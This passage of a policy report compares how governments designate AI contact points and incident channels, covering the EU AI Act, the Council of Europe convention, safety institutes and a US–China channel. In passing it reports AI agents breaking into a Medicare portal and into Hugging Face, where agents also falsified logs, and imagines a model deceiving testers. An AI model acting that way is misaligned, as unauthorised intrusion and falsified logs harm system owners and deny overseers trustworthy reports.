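The Act also says little about availability. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 70* requires governments to publish how to reach the contact point "through electronic communication means". Unlike the nuclear accident convention and the health regulations, that wording doesn't require anyone to be on duty at night. An inbox checked once a day, like the one at Services Australia, would probably satisfy it.

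### The Board and the AI Office

Each government also sends one representative to the European AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The representative serves for three years and is the country's contact point for the Board, so a member state can have two official contacts, in different agencies. The Board cannot give orders. At the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, governments compared their experience of appointing market surveillance authorities, among other things, and the Board decided to elect its chair for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

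The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which companies can adapt to many uses. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies that provide these models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 29 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

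The Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July, expanded the Office's responsibilities that summer. The Office now also supervises AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the Office would supervise a chatbot that OpenAI built on its own model, while a Portuguese authority would supervise a recruitment tool that a Portuguese firm built on the same model.

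Under the nuclear and chemical treaties, international staff normally reach a private company through its government, whereas the AI Office can write to the company directly. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected. Writing directly avoids the slow step of going through a government, but a national contact point may then learn of an incident in its own country only if the Commission passes the answer on.

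Members of the public can complain to the Office through an online form. The Office can forward complaints that belong with a national authority, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

### Where an incident report goes

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that made it, to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

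Suppose a Danish company sells an Irish ambulance service a system that ranks emergency calls. On 1 March 2028 the system ranks a heart attack too low and the patient dies. Under the 2024 text of the Act, the report would travel like this:

1. The ambulance service notices the error the same day and tells the company.
2. The company must report to the market surveillance authority in Ireland, where the death happened, as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The last possible date is 11 March, because the limit for a death is ten days. It is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for most other incidents.
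3. The Irish authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which might include ordering the company to withdraw the system.
4. The authority must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has taken any action. The Act refers here to the EU's general procedure for dangerous products, which includes a rapid alert system that other member states can read.

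If the system had instead discriminated against callers with foreign accents, the Irish authority would also have to inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

The time limit runs from the day the company or its customer becomes aware of the incident. This is stricter than the health regulations, whose 24 hours start only after a government has assessed an outbreak. The company also does not need a minister to approve its report. The fourth step is weaker because its deadline is "immediately" rather than a set number of hours, and the Commission may not know that a report exists until the national authority sends it.

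The single point of contact has no stated role in any of these steps. A foreign company with an urgent report must work out which of a country's supervisors is responsible, unless the contact point has arranged to receive reports and pass them on. The company does not report directly to the Danish authorities, who are closest to it and its engineers.

Companies may also disagree about what counts as serious. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies this as a key problem, because 27 countries will have to apply the threshold in the same way. The European Commission wants the reports to work as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns (*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, 2025). If one product causes a single accident in each of five countries, no national authority will see a pattern in its own files, so someone has to combine the five reports.

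Under the amended Act, some reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 73*. This fits the Office's new responsibility for certain systems.

There is no record yet of how well the procedure works. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so companies probably have little to report under it before those dates. Systems already on the market by then will mostly stay outside the Act unless their makers significantly change the design, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

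For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 instead obliges providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. If the agent in the Medicare case had broken into a European health agency instead, and the five days had run from OpenAI's internal record of the incident, the report would have been due on 17 August 2026, more than three weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. The duty may not cover an agent that a company runs only internally, because the Act's obligations apply to models on the EU market.

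### Who missed the deadline

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In June that year, the Commission's digital department reminded all 27 member states that it expected a list of authorities, the choice of contact point, the rules on fines, and a report on whether the authorities had enough money and staff. The European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) included questions for governments that were going to miss the deadline.

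The table combines Pinto's study with a country-by-country survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. It also includes the Commission's list of contact points, as reported by Marcelin and in ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025), and figures that the Commission confirmed, according to *Ευρώπη* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

| Date | Position among the 27 member states |
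|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | 13 had not announced any authorities; 21 had not sent a bill to parliament |
| 3 September 2025 | 7 were on the Commission's list of contact points |
| March 2026 | 8 were on the list |
| 17 June 2026 | 9 had designated both kinds of authority, 12 had got part of the way and 6 had designated none |
| 9 November 2026 | 16 were still late: 10 had made only a provisional choice and 6 had made none |

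The rows measure slightly different things, and a country described as "late" may still have an office that answers enquiries. Spain set up a special AI agency in 2023, and it was on the Commission's list by September 2025. The Future of Life Institute still put Spain in its middle group in June 2026 because the country had no notifying authority. Hungary is harder to explain, because the institute lists a 2025 government decree that gave the job to a minister, but in November 2026 Hungary was among the six countries without an authority, together with Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Slovakia.

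Pinto gives three reasons for the early delays. In France, ministries and agencies reportedly argued for months over who would get which powers. In Luxembourg, the government sent a bill to parliament well before the deadline, but parliament had not finished considering it. Germany's early election in 2025 slowed most government business.

The design of the AI Act probably contributed to the delay. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, many governments named an office first and left the legislation for later. Under the AI Act, the single point of contact must be a market surveillance authority, which in most countries needs a new law before it can investigate or fine AI companies. Most governments therefore had to pass a law before they could properly designate a contact. This may produce stronger offices, but many countries had no confirmed contact for more than a year.

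Another list required by the same Act supports this explanation. Governments also had until November 2024 to identify the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions. These bodies already existed. Some governments missed that deadline too, but all 27 had named theirs by June 2026.

The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a late government, and the case may end up in the EU's Court of Justice. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking it to do so. The lawmakers who passed the Omnibus had meanwhile given governments and companies more time, citing delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Late governments therefore helped delay protections in countries that had met the deadline, such as Denmark.

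### Which agencies got the job

By June 2026, 21 governments had chosen or proposed a lead authority, which in nearly every case was also to be the single point of contact. The Future of Life Institute's survey shows a clear preference for communications regulators:

| Type of lead authority | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Communications regulator | 9 | Cyprus, Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden |
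| Digital agency or inspectorate | 4 | Denmark, Malta, Netherlands, Slovakia |
| New body for AI | 2 | Poland, Spain |
| Consumer protection agency | 2 | France, Latvia |
| Minister | 2 | Hungary, Ireland |
| Cybersecurity agency | 1 | Italy |
| Data protection authority | 1 | Luxembourg |

Communications regulators have engineers, inspectors and long experience of dealing with large companies and EU institutions. Data protection authorities had hoped for a bigger role. In July 2024 their joint European board recommended that governments make them both supervisors of high-risk AI and single points of contact, because they were independent and already knew the subject. Of the 14 national plans that Pinto examined, nine gave the data protection authority some market surveillance work, but only Luxembourg's made it the contact point. Five plans, including Germany's, left it out completely. The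 German data protection authorities called the decision a "massive weakening of fundamental rights".

The number of authorities behind each contact point varies even more, from one to 13 in the 14 plans. Half the countries had three or fewer, and the rest had five or more. France later announced 17 authorities.

Cyprus has the simplest arrangement. Its Commissioner of Communications is the notifying authority, the only market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. Messages from Brussels therefore reach an office that can act on them, and it is clear who is responsible. But one small regulator must be able to judge AI in hospitals, banks and police stations.

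Ireland instead gave market surveillance to 15 existing bodies. In September 2025 its government said it was one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the Act, according to Euronews (2025). The enterprise minister became the temporary contact point, and the government planned to hand this role to a new National AI Office by August 2026. Ireland could name its authorities quickly because they already existed, but it then needed the new office to coordinate all 15.

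Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, was presenting itself as the contact point before it had the powers that go with the role. In February 2026 the cabinet adopted a bill making the agency the market surveillance authority, but in June both houses of parliament still had to pass it. Technology's Legal Edge reports that an earlier draft left financial and other sector regulators in charge of their own fields. While the bill was pending, Germany had something close to a contact post, since other governments knew whom to call but the agency could not yet use the Act's powers against a company.

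### One supervisor or many

Critics of the Irish and French approach argue that when many bodies share a task, each can assume that another is doing it. If an insurer's AI system sets life insurance prices using health records it should never have had, the financial supervisor may leave the case to the data protection authority, which may see it as a pricing problem for the financial supervisor, while the consumer agency waits for both. In France, up to three bodies share responsibility for a single area of AI use. Pinto describes a complex and expansive bureaucracy across Europe, at a time when the EU is trying to simplify its digital laws. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that governments are struggling to make their regulators cooperate across sectors and borders.

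The case for sector regulators is that they understand what the AI is used for. To judge whether a diagnostic system is dangerous, an inspector has to understand the disease, the hospital and the treatment that follows a wrong result. A medicines agency already has such people, while a telecoms regulator would need to hire them. The Act favours sector regulators by default, giving existing authorities oversight of AI in products that EU safety law already covers and financial supervisors oversight of AI used by banks. A government that wants a different arrangement must justify it to the Commission.

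Companies have their own reason to prefer a single regulator, since a factory machine containing AI could otherwise fall under two sets of rules. During the Omnibus negotiations, the German company Siemens called for an end to this double regulation. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, replied that moving AI completely into sector laws would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

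The argument from expertise is convincing for inspections and decisions but much weaker for incoming warnings, because the person who receives a warning about a heart monitor needs to know whom to alert and does not need to know how the device works. The argument also does not address incidents that cross sectors, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital, a bank and a ministry in one night. A country can keep its 15 regulators and still have one desk that takes every report, assigns it to a named body within hours and checks that the body has responded. The Act allows this but does not require it. Its contact points, like most focal points under the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety, cannot order the other authorities to act.

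Governments have moved towards a single contact point in the neighbouring field of cybersecurity and data incident reporting. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, backed one entry point in each country for incident reports under several EU laws, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). This is still a proposal, and the European Parliament had not adopted its position by late November.

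### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. American officials wanted the treaty to cover only governments' own use of AI, while campaign groups pressed for strict duties and independent oversight. Many European governments preferred a flexible text that more countries would sign, since the AI Act would bind them anyway. The final version applies its full obligations to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each country chooses how to deal with risks from other private companies, and no country has to apply the treaty to activities that protect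 its national security. Hoxtell expects these exemptions to limit the treaty's effect.

Four articles determine what national offices would have to do:

- **Article 23** creates a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the member countries. It can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes. The Council of Europe's own staff serve as its secretariat.
- **Article 24** requires each country to report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference decides on the format.
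- **Article 25** tells countries to exchange useful information, "as appropriate", about AI that could significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Article 26** requires each country to have at least one effective mechanism for overseeing compliance.

None of these articles requires a focal point. A government has to send someone to the Conference and file its report, but different ministries could do these jobs, and the government need not publish a telephone number. The treaty does not require governments to warn other countries of an incident, and its shortest deadline is the two years allowed for the first report. A government that wanted only to comply could have an official work on the treaty for a few weeks a year.

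Oversight bodies must meet stricter requirements. They must work independently and impartially, and have sufficient powers, expertise and resources. The treaty's explanatory report interprets independence by how a body functions, so an oversight unit inside a government department can qualify if it is separate enough from the people it checks. A country that chooses several bodies must help them cooperate "where practicable".

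Because the treaty is mainly about how governments use AI, the office that represents a country should probably not be the one that oversees its compliance. A minister can act as the contact point for a law about companies, as in Ireland, but could hardly judge impartially whether the government's own welfare or policing software respects human rights. An ombudsman or a data protection authority would be better placed to do that, while the foreign or justice ministry attends the Conference.

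The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By September 2026 only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it. The treaty takes effect only after a further three months once it has the five ratifications, so it cannot be in force in December 2026 even if other governments ratified it in the autumn. Because the EU joined as a single party on behalf of its 27 members, the missing ratifications will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway and Switzerland.

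## AI networks, organisations and incident channels between governments, 2023 to 2026

Governments already deal with each other on AI in less formal ways while the Council of Europe's convention is awaiting ratifications. Two arrangements from 2026 are meant to provide warnings of incidents. Of these channels, only the network of testers and the UN's cyber directory are in regular use.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it is for | Position in early December 2026 |
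|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government testing bodies | Shared methods and joint tests of models | In operation since November 2024 |
| UN cyber contact directory | Diplomatic and technical contacts | Messages about cyber incidents | In operation since May 2024 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Governments, through various ministries | Standards and access to technology | Agreement signed, organisation being set up |
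| US–China incident channel | Offices not yet public | Messages about AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026, details unpublished |
| France-led declaration | Governments and AI companies | Information sharing and early warnings | Endorsed in November 2026, voluntary |

### Testers who talk directly

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. A year later, ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. China had attended the Bletchley summit but was not a founding member of the network.

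The bodies that represent these members differ in kind. Singapore's institute is a research centre at a university, South Korea's belongs to a state-funded electronics laboratory, and Japan's is part of an agency that promotes information technology. The Commission sends its AI Office, which is also a regulator.

The institutes' main joint work is testing AI models. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on general knowledge, sticking to the facts in a supplied text, and performance in several languages. In the second, which covered ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, the safeguards of the two models tested tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for hacking.

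Results like these are hard to send through a foreign ministry, because a diplomat could report that two countries disagreed but not why. Suppose institutes in two countries put the same 500 prompts to the same model. One counts 60 harmful answers (12 per cent) and the other counts 100 (20 per cent). Two engineers can compare the answers they counted and discover that the second institute had included 35 in which the model refused and then added a harmless general remark. Without those, the second institute's figure is 65 (13 per cent), close to the first's.

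The network is based on a mission statement, not a treaty. Members don't have to report to one another, and a change of government can change an institute's role. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

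The network also does not alert its members to incidents. Australia and the United States both belonged to it when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, but Australia's institute did not hear about the break-in until nine days after the company's email.

### The case for more than one door

The best-known defence of direct contact between specialists is *A New World Order* (2004) by Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law. She argued that states now act abroad through their regulators, judges and legislators as well as acting as single units. These officials deal with their foreign counterparts, exchange information, help one another enforce national laws and gradually bring their rules closer together.

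If the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspects that someone used inside information to buy shares through a foreign bank, it can ask the securities regulator in the bank's country for the account records under an agreement between the two agencies. A formal request through justice ministries can take many months, and the officials who handle it may know little about share trading. Requiring all messages to pass through one national office would bring back some of that delay.

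Critics replied that voters can barely see such networks and that rich countries tend to run them. The Basel Committee, which sets capital standards for banks, consisted for decades of supervisors and central bankers from about a dozen wealthy states, though many other countries adopted its rules. A network of ten AI testers, with Kenya as its only African member, is open to the same criticism.

After studying networks of banking, securities and competition regulators, Pierre-Hugues Verdier concluded in 2009 that they worked well where everyone gained from coordinating, and badly where national interests clashed or someone had to enforce the result. If that is right, the institutes can agree on how to test a model, but not on whether one country must withdraw a model that another fears. Someone with a mandate from the whole government would have to handle that question.

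Slaughter's argument therefore works well for test results and technical warnings but is weak for disputes. A country can have both kinds of contact, as long as foreigners can find out which to use.

### The UN's directory of cyber contacts

Governments already have a directory of national contacts for cyberattacks. A UN working group open to all member states agreed on its design in July 2023, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs opened it in May 2024. Each government may name a diplomatic contact, usually in its foreign ministry, and a technical contact, usually in its national computer emergency response team. Taking part is voluntary, and by early 2025 more than 110 of the UN's 193 members had named at least one contact.

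Suppose a hospital in Ghana loses access to its files in an attack from a rented server in Portugal, and both countries have contacts in the directory.

1. Ghana's technical contact looks up its Portuguese counterpart and sends the server's address, the times of the attack and a request to disconnect it.
2. The Portuguese contact acknowledges the message and asks the company that owns the server to examine it.
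3. If the evidence points to a government instead of a criminal gang, Ghana's foreign ministry raises the matter through the diplomatic contacts, while the technicians carry on with the server.

The acknowledgement commits Portugal to very little. A group of government experts at the UN wrote in 2021 that a state should acknowledge such a notice, and that doing so does not mean it agrees with the contents. This rule is useful because an official who feared that a reply might count as an admission would probably wait for legal advice before replying.

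The directory's managers are supposed to send every contact a test message twice a year. UN staff also ran a simulation exercise in 2025 and have prepared an optional template for messages. Regular tests matter even where taking part is compulsory, since fewer than half of the nuclear accident contact points confirmed a test message in 2024. In July 2025 governments agreed to continue the directory under a permanent UN body on cyber security.

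An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer causes a cyber incident, so two governments in the directory could already use it for such a case. The directory is less suited to other AI risks. A computer emergency team would struggle to handle a report that a new model gives usable advice on making a pathogen, and might not know which laboratory or ministry to alert. Companies have no access to the directory, so a firm whose agent has misbehaved must first tell its own government.

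### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is based on a treaty, unlike the institutes' network and the UN directory. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, and ten African and 12 Asian states, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. More countries signed later, bringing the number of founding members to 38 by 9 November, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua.

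The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A Kazakh summary of the draft, reported by the legal news site Zakon.kz, adds that the agreement covers only civilian uses and is meant to narrow the technological gap between countries. The Russian government lists more concrete functions, according to the news agency Interfax: bringing technical standards closer together, helping AI products work together, and encouraging open-source software.

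These official descriptions mention neither a duty to report incidents nor a requirement that each member set up a national office. Work on standards and training needs someone to attend meetings, answer letters and find the right engineers at home. A contact post could do that, but a country that hoped to benefit much from the organisation would want a coordinating office that knew what its universities and companies needed.

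The posts held by the people who signed give some idea of which ministries may take on the work. Foreign ministers signed for China, Laos and Pakistan. Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI and digital development, and Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports a further signing in Beijing on 31 July, where Togo's digital minister and Brunei's minister of transport and communications signed alongside ambassadors from Iran and Sudan. An ambassador's signature says little about which ministry is responsible, because embassies often sign for whichever one is in charge.

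Russia shows how easily it can become unclear who speaks for a state. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists Maxim Oreshkin, a senior official in President Vladimir Putin's office, among those who signed. Interfax, citing a deputy prime minister's staff, reported that the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, had signed for Russia. According to the broadcaster Vesti, Russia's foreign ministry was to tell China that Russia has accepted the agreement. Three offices were involved within four months, and a different one may end up handling the organisation's daily business.

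China has ratified the agreement, but the legal position of the organisation as a whole is less clear. The standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, according to the decision reproduced in Beijing Daily. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify and described the organisation as still being set up, Xinhua reported. The Russian business site Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's resolution accepting the agreement, so the date may apply only to Russia's decision.

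China proposed and hosts the organisation, and is also its depositary, the government that receives other countries' ratifications and keeps the official text. None of this is improper, and the United States has played similar roles for other organisations. But if the organisation began to collect incident reports, a member with a complaint about a Chinese model might hesitate to send it to Shanghai, just as China might hesitate to report to an office in Washington.

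### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The channel between the United States and China links the governments whose companies build most of the leading models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the idea of the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026. Late on 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries would have a channel for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The dialogue would next meet by November.

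China's foreign ministry described both in similar terms, but used "AI" where the White House used Trump's preferred name, "super intelligence". Wu reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. It is unclear which line they would use to report that an AI-controlled military drone had strayed across a border.

An earlier agreement between the same governments was more specific. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi set up a dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The White House named the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security as the American chairs, and listed the four Chinese bodies that would take part under an official of ministerial rank. The dialogue was to meet twice a year and review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests. It had met three times by the end of 2016.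 The first Trump administration replaced it with another dialogue, which met once, in 2017. Even a dialogue with named officials and a duty to answer requests can lapse within two years when governments lose interest.

Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. Beforehand, Bessent expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Afterwards he instead announced that both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation. The incident channel does not appear in his account, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding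 seems to also cover conventional operations.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody announced what these would be or when officials would negotiate them, and the trip mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

The American and Chinese governments have yet to settle, or at least to publish, much of how a warning would pass between them if, for example, an AI agent run by an American company got into the network of a Chinese electricity firm.

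1. The company notices and tells an American agency. Both governments would first need rules that oblige big AI companies to do this, the China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.
2. The agency decides whether the incident is serious enough to report to China. No threshold is public.
3. An official gets clearance and sends the message. The White House and China's foreign ministry have agreed on a channel without saying publicly which office will sit at either end.
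4. The Chinese office acknowledges the message and warns the electricity firm. Neither government has announced a duty to reply or a time limit.

Triolo thinks the channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in the existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The Treasury could hardly do the job alone, since it does not test models. If one country staffed the channel with engineers and the other with diplomats, they would repeat the mismatch of the 2024 Geneva talks, with less time to resolve it.

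### What would count as an incident

Specialists who spoke to VOA suggest different thresholds. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, wants both leaders to be told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

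They were giving a reporter examples, so none of these is a drafted rule. Applied literally to four invented cases, though, they lead to quite different results:

| Invented incident | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | Straight to the leaders (Sisson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent copies unpublished figures from a health portal | Yes | No | No |
| An agent's mistake shuts down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
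| An agent enters a nuclear command network and changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| A laboratory finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers | No | No | No |

A test based only on harm would miss the most dangerous intrusion in the table, because nothing has broken yet. A test based on access would catch it, but could also produce a great many messages. In one exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If every agent's break-in required a separate message, the receiving staff would soon stop reading carefully. A workable rule might require a message when there is serious harm or when an agent has entered any system on an agreed list, with related break-ins grouped together. Neither government will want to give the other a list of its most sensitive systems,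 so the agreed list would have to name types of system, such as power grids and hospitals.

No such rule would cover the laboratory in the last row. Sisson divides incidents into two broad kinds, deliberate attacks with AI and unexpected behaviour during research, which would include the laboratory's case. But a company would be reluctant to let its government tell a foreign rival about an unreleased model, and that subject seems more likely to come up in the September dialogue on risks than on an emergency line.

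The agents at Hugging Face also tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. An office that relies on an AI company's logs could therefore pass on a false account in good faith. Older focal points rarely had to face this problem because a radiation monitor, for example, does not falsify its readings. It would be safer to send the first message at once, mark it as unconfirmed and correct it later, as the nuclear accident convention allows.

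### Whether the other side would believe it

The channel might be most valuable for telling the other government that an apparent attack was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. LaRoche still called a hotline a possible step in the right direction.

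A calculation with invented numbers shows when a notice would help. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think there is a 40 per cent chance that Washington sent it on purpose. They expect the American office to send a notice after 90 per cent of accidents, and a false notice as cover after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks. Out of 100 such intrusions, 60 would be accidents and produce 54 notices, while 40 would be attacks and produce 12. If a notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to 12 in 66, or 18 per cent.

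If no notice arrives, 34 cases remain, of which 28 are attacks, so the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack rises to 82 per cent. A working channel therefore makes silence more suspicious than it was before, which is dangerous if the American office is merely slow.

Suppose that American companies tell their government about only half of the accidents. The 60 accidents then produce 27 notices, and the 12 false notices make up a larger share of the total. A notice lowers suspicion only to 31 per cent, and silence raises it only to 46 per cent. Both are much less informative than before, although the channel itself has not changed. This supports Triolo's view that reporting inside each country has to come first.

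A notice is also more convincing if it includes information an attacker would keep secret, such as the addresses the agent used, a copy of its instructions or a way to shut it down. But this information may reveal how the company's systems work, and China's reply may reveal how it detects intruders. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

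Past experience with such channels supports modest hopes. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock and had been exchanging arms control notices since 1988. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but Russia admitted nothing. China has sometimes refused to talk. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined.

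Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work on the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. A dialogue could still build some confidence and help each government understand the risks. Chan told AFP, in a report that The Straits Times carried, that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he believes America is ahead.

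An incident channel requires much less than a treaty of that kind, since it involves no inspections and no limits on what either country may build. Both governments would also gain from avoiding a conflict that started with a software error. By Verdier's reasoning, this sort of cooperation can work between rivals, at least for accidents, but it will do little about deliberate attacks by a government.

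### An early warning without an obligation

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian firm Cohere endorsed the declaration that France put together in November 2026, alongside Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, according to Global News, a Canadian broadcaster. The companies and governments committed to share more information and to have "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents".

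A control incident presumably means one in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes, which would include the break-in at Medicare. With the companies in the arrangement, a warning might go straight from the firm that found a problem to the countries at risk, without waiting for the firm's own government to learn of it and approve the message. Whether it does depends on where the firm sends it. A promise to warn Norway, for example, is of limited use if the company's night staff haven't been told which Norwegian office to call.

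The signatories also promised to work on a public collection of risk assessments, with sensitive details removed and in a standard format so readers could compare models. This could help smaller governments without their own testing institutes. For example, a Bahraini official who received a warning about a model could at least look up what its maker had said about it.

The declaration is not binding, so nobody has to do any of this. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. He pointed to Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where an attacker carried out a mass shooting in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the year before and had not told the police. The company was free to decide whether to share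 the information it had, and it would still be free to do so under the declaration.

His criticism is strongest for incidents that embarrass the company. A company that finds its agent in a foreign hospital's network has reasons to report it, since the hospital may find out anyway and the company will want to keep its customers' trust. But it may also wait because of lawyers' advice, a coming product launch or the hope that nobody noticed. Under a voluntary system, companies will therefore report embarrassing incidents less often than others. The declaration's signatories also call on governments to develop legal frameworks, partly to protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage, so they do not seem to regard voluntary promises as sufficient either.

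## What proposed AI treaties would ask of national bodies

Several researchers have drafted rules that would bind governments, but no government has adopted any of them. One draft specifies the number of hours allowed for a reply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) described the international proposals as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. Most of the proposals would limit or monitor the training of the largest AI models, which takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors can count.

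The proposals cover chips in detail but national offices only briefly. The clearest instruction is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a complete draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The treaty would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Article IX would require each state to create a domestic agency or give the job to an existing one. The agency would keep in touch with researchers working close to forbidden topics, punish those who break the rules, and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries.

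That article covers only research. For chips and training runs, the draft places the duties on "each Party" and lets governments decide which office carries them out. The role of a focal point in these proposals is therefore mostly inferred from the need for somebody in the government to keep the register and answer the questions.

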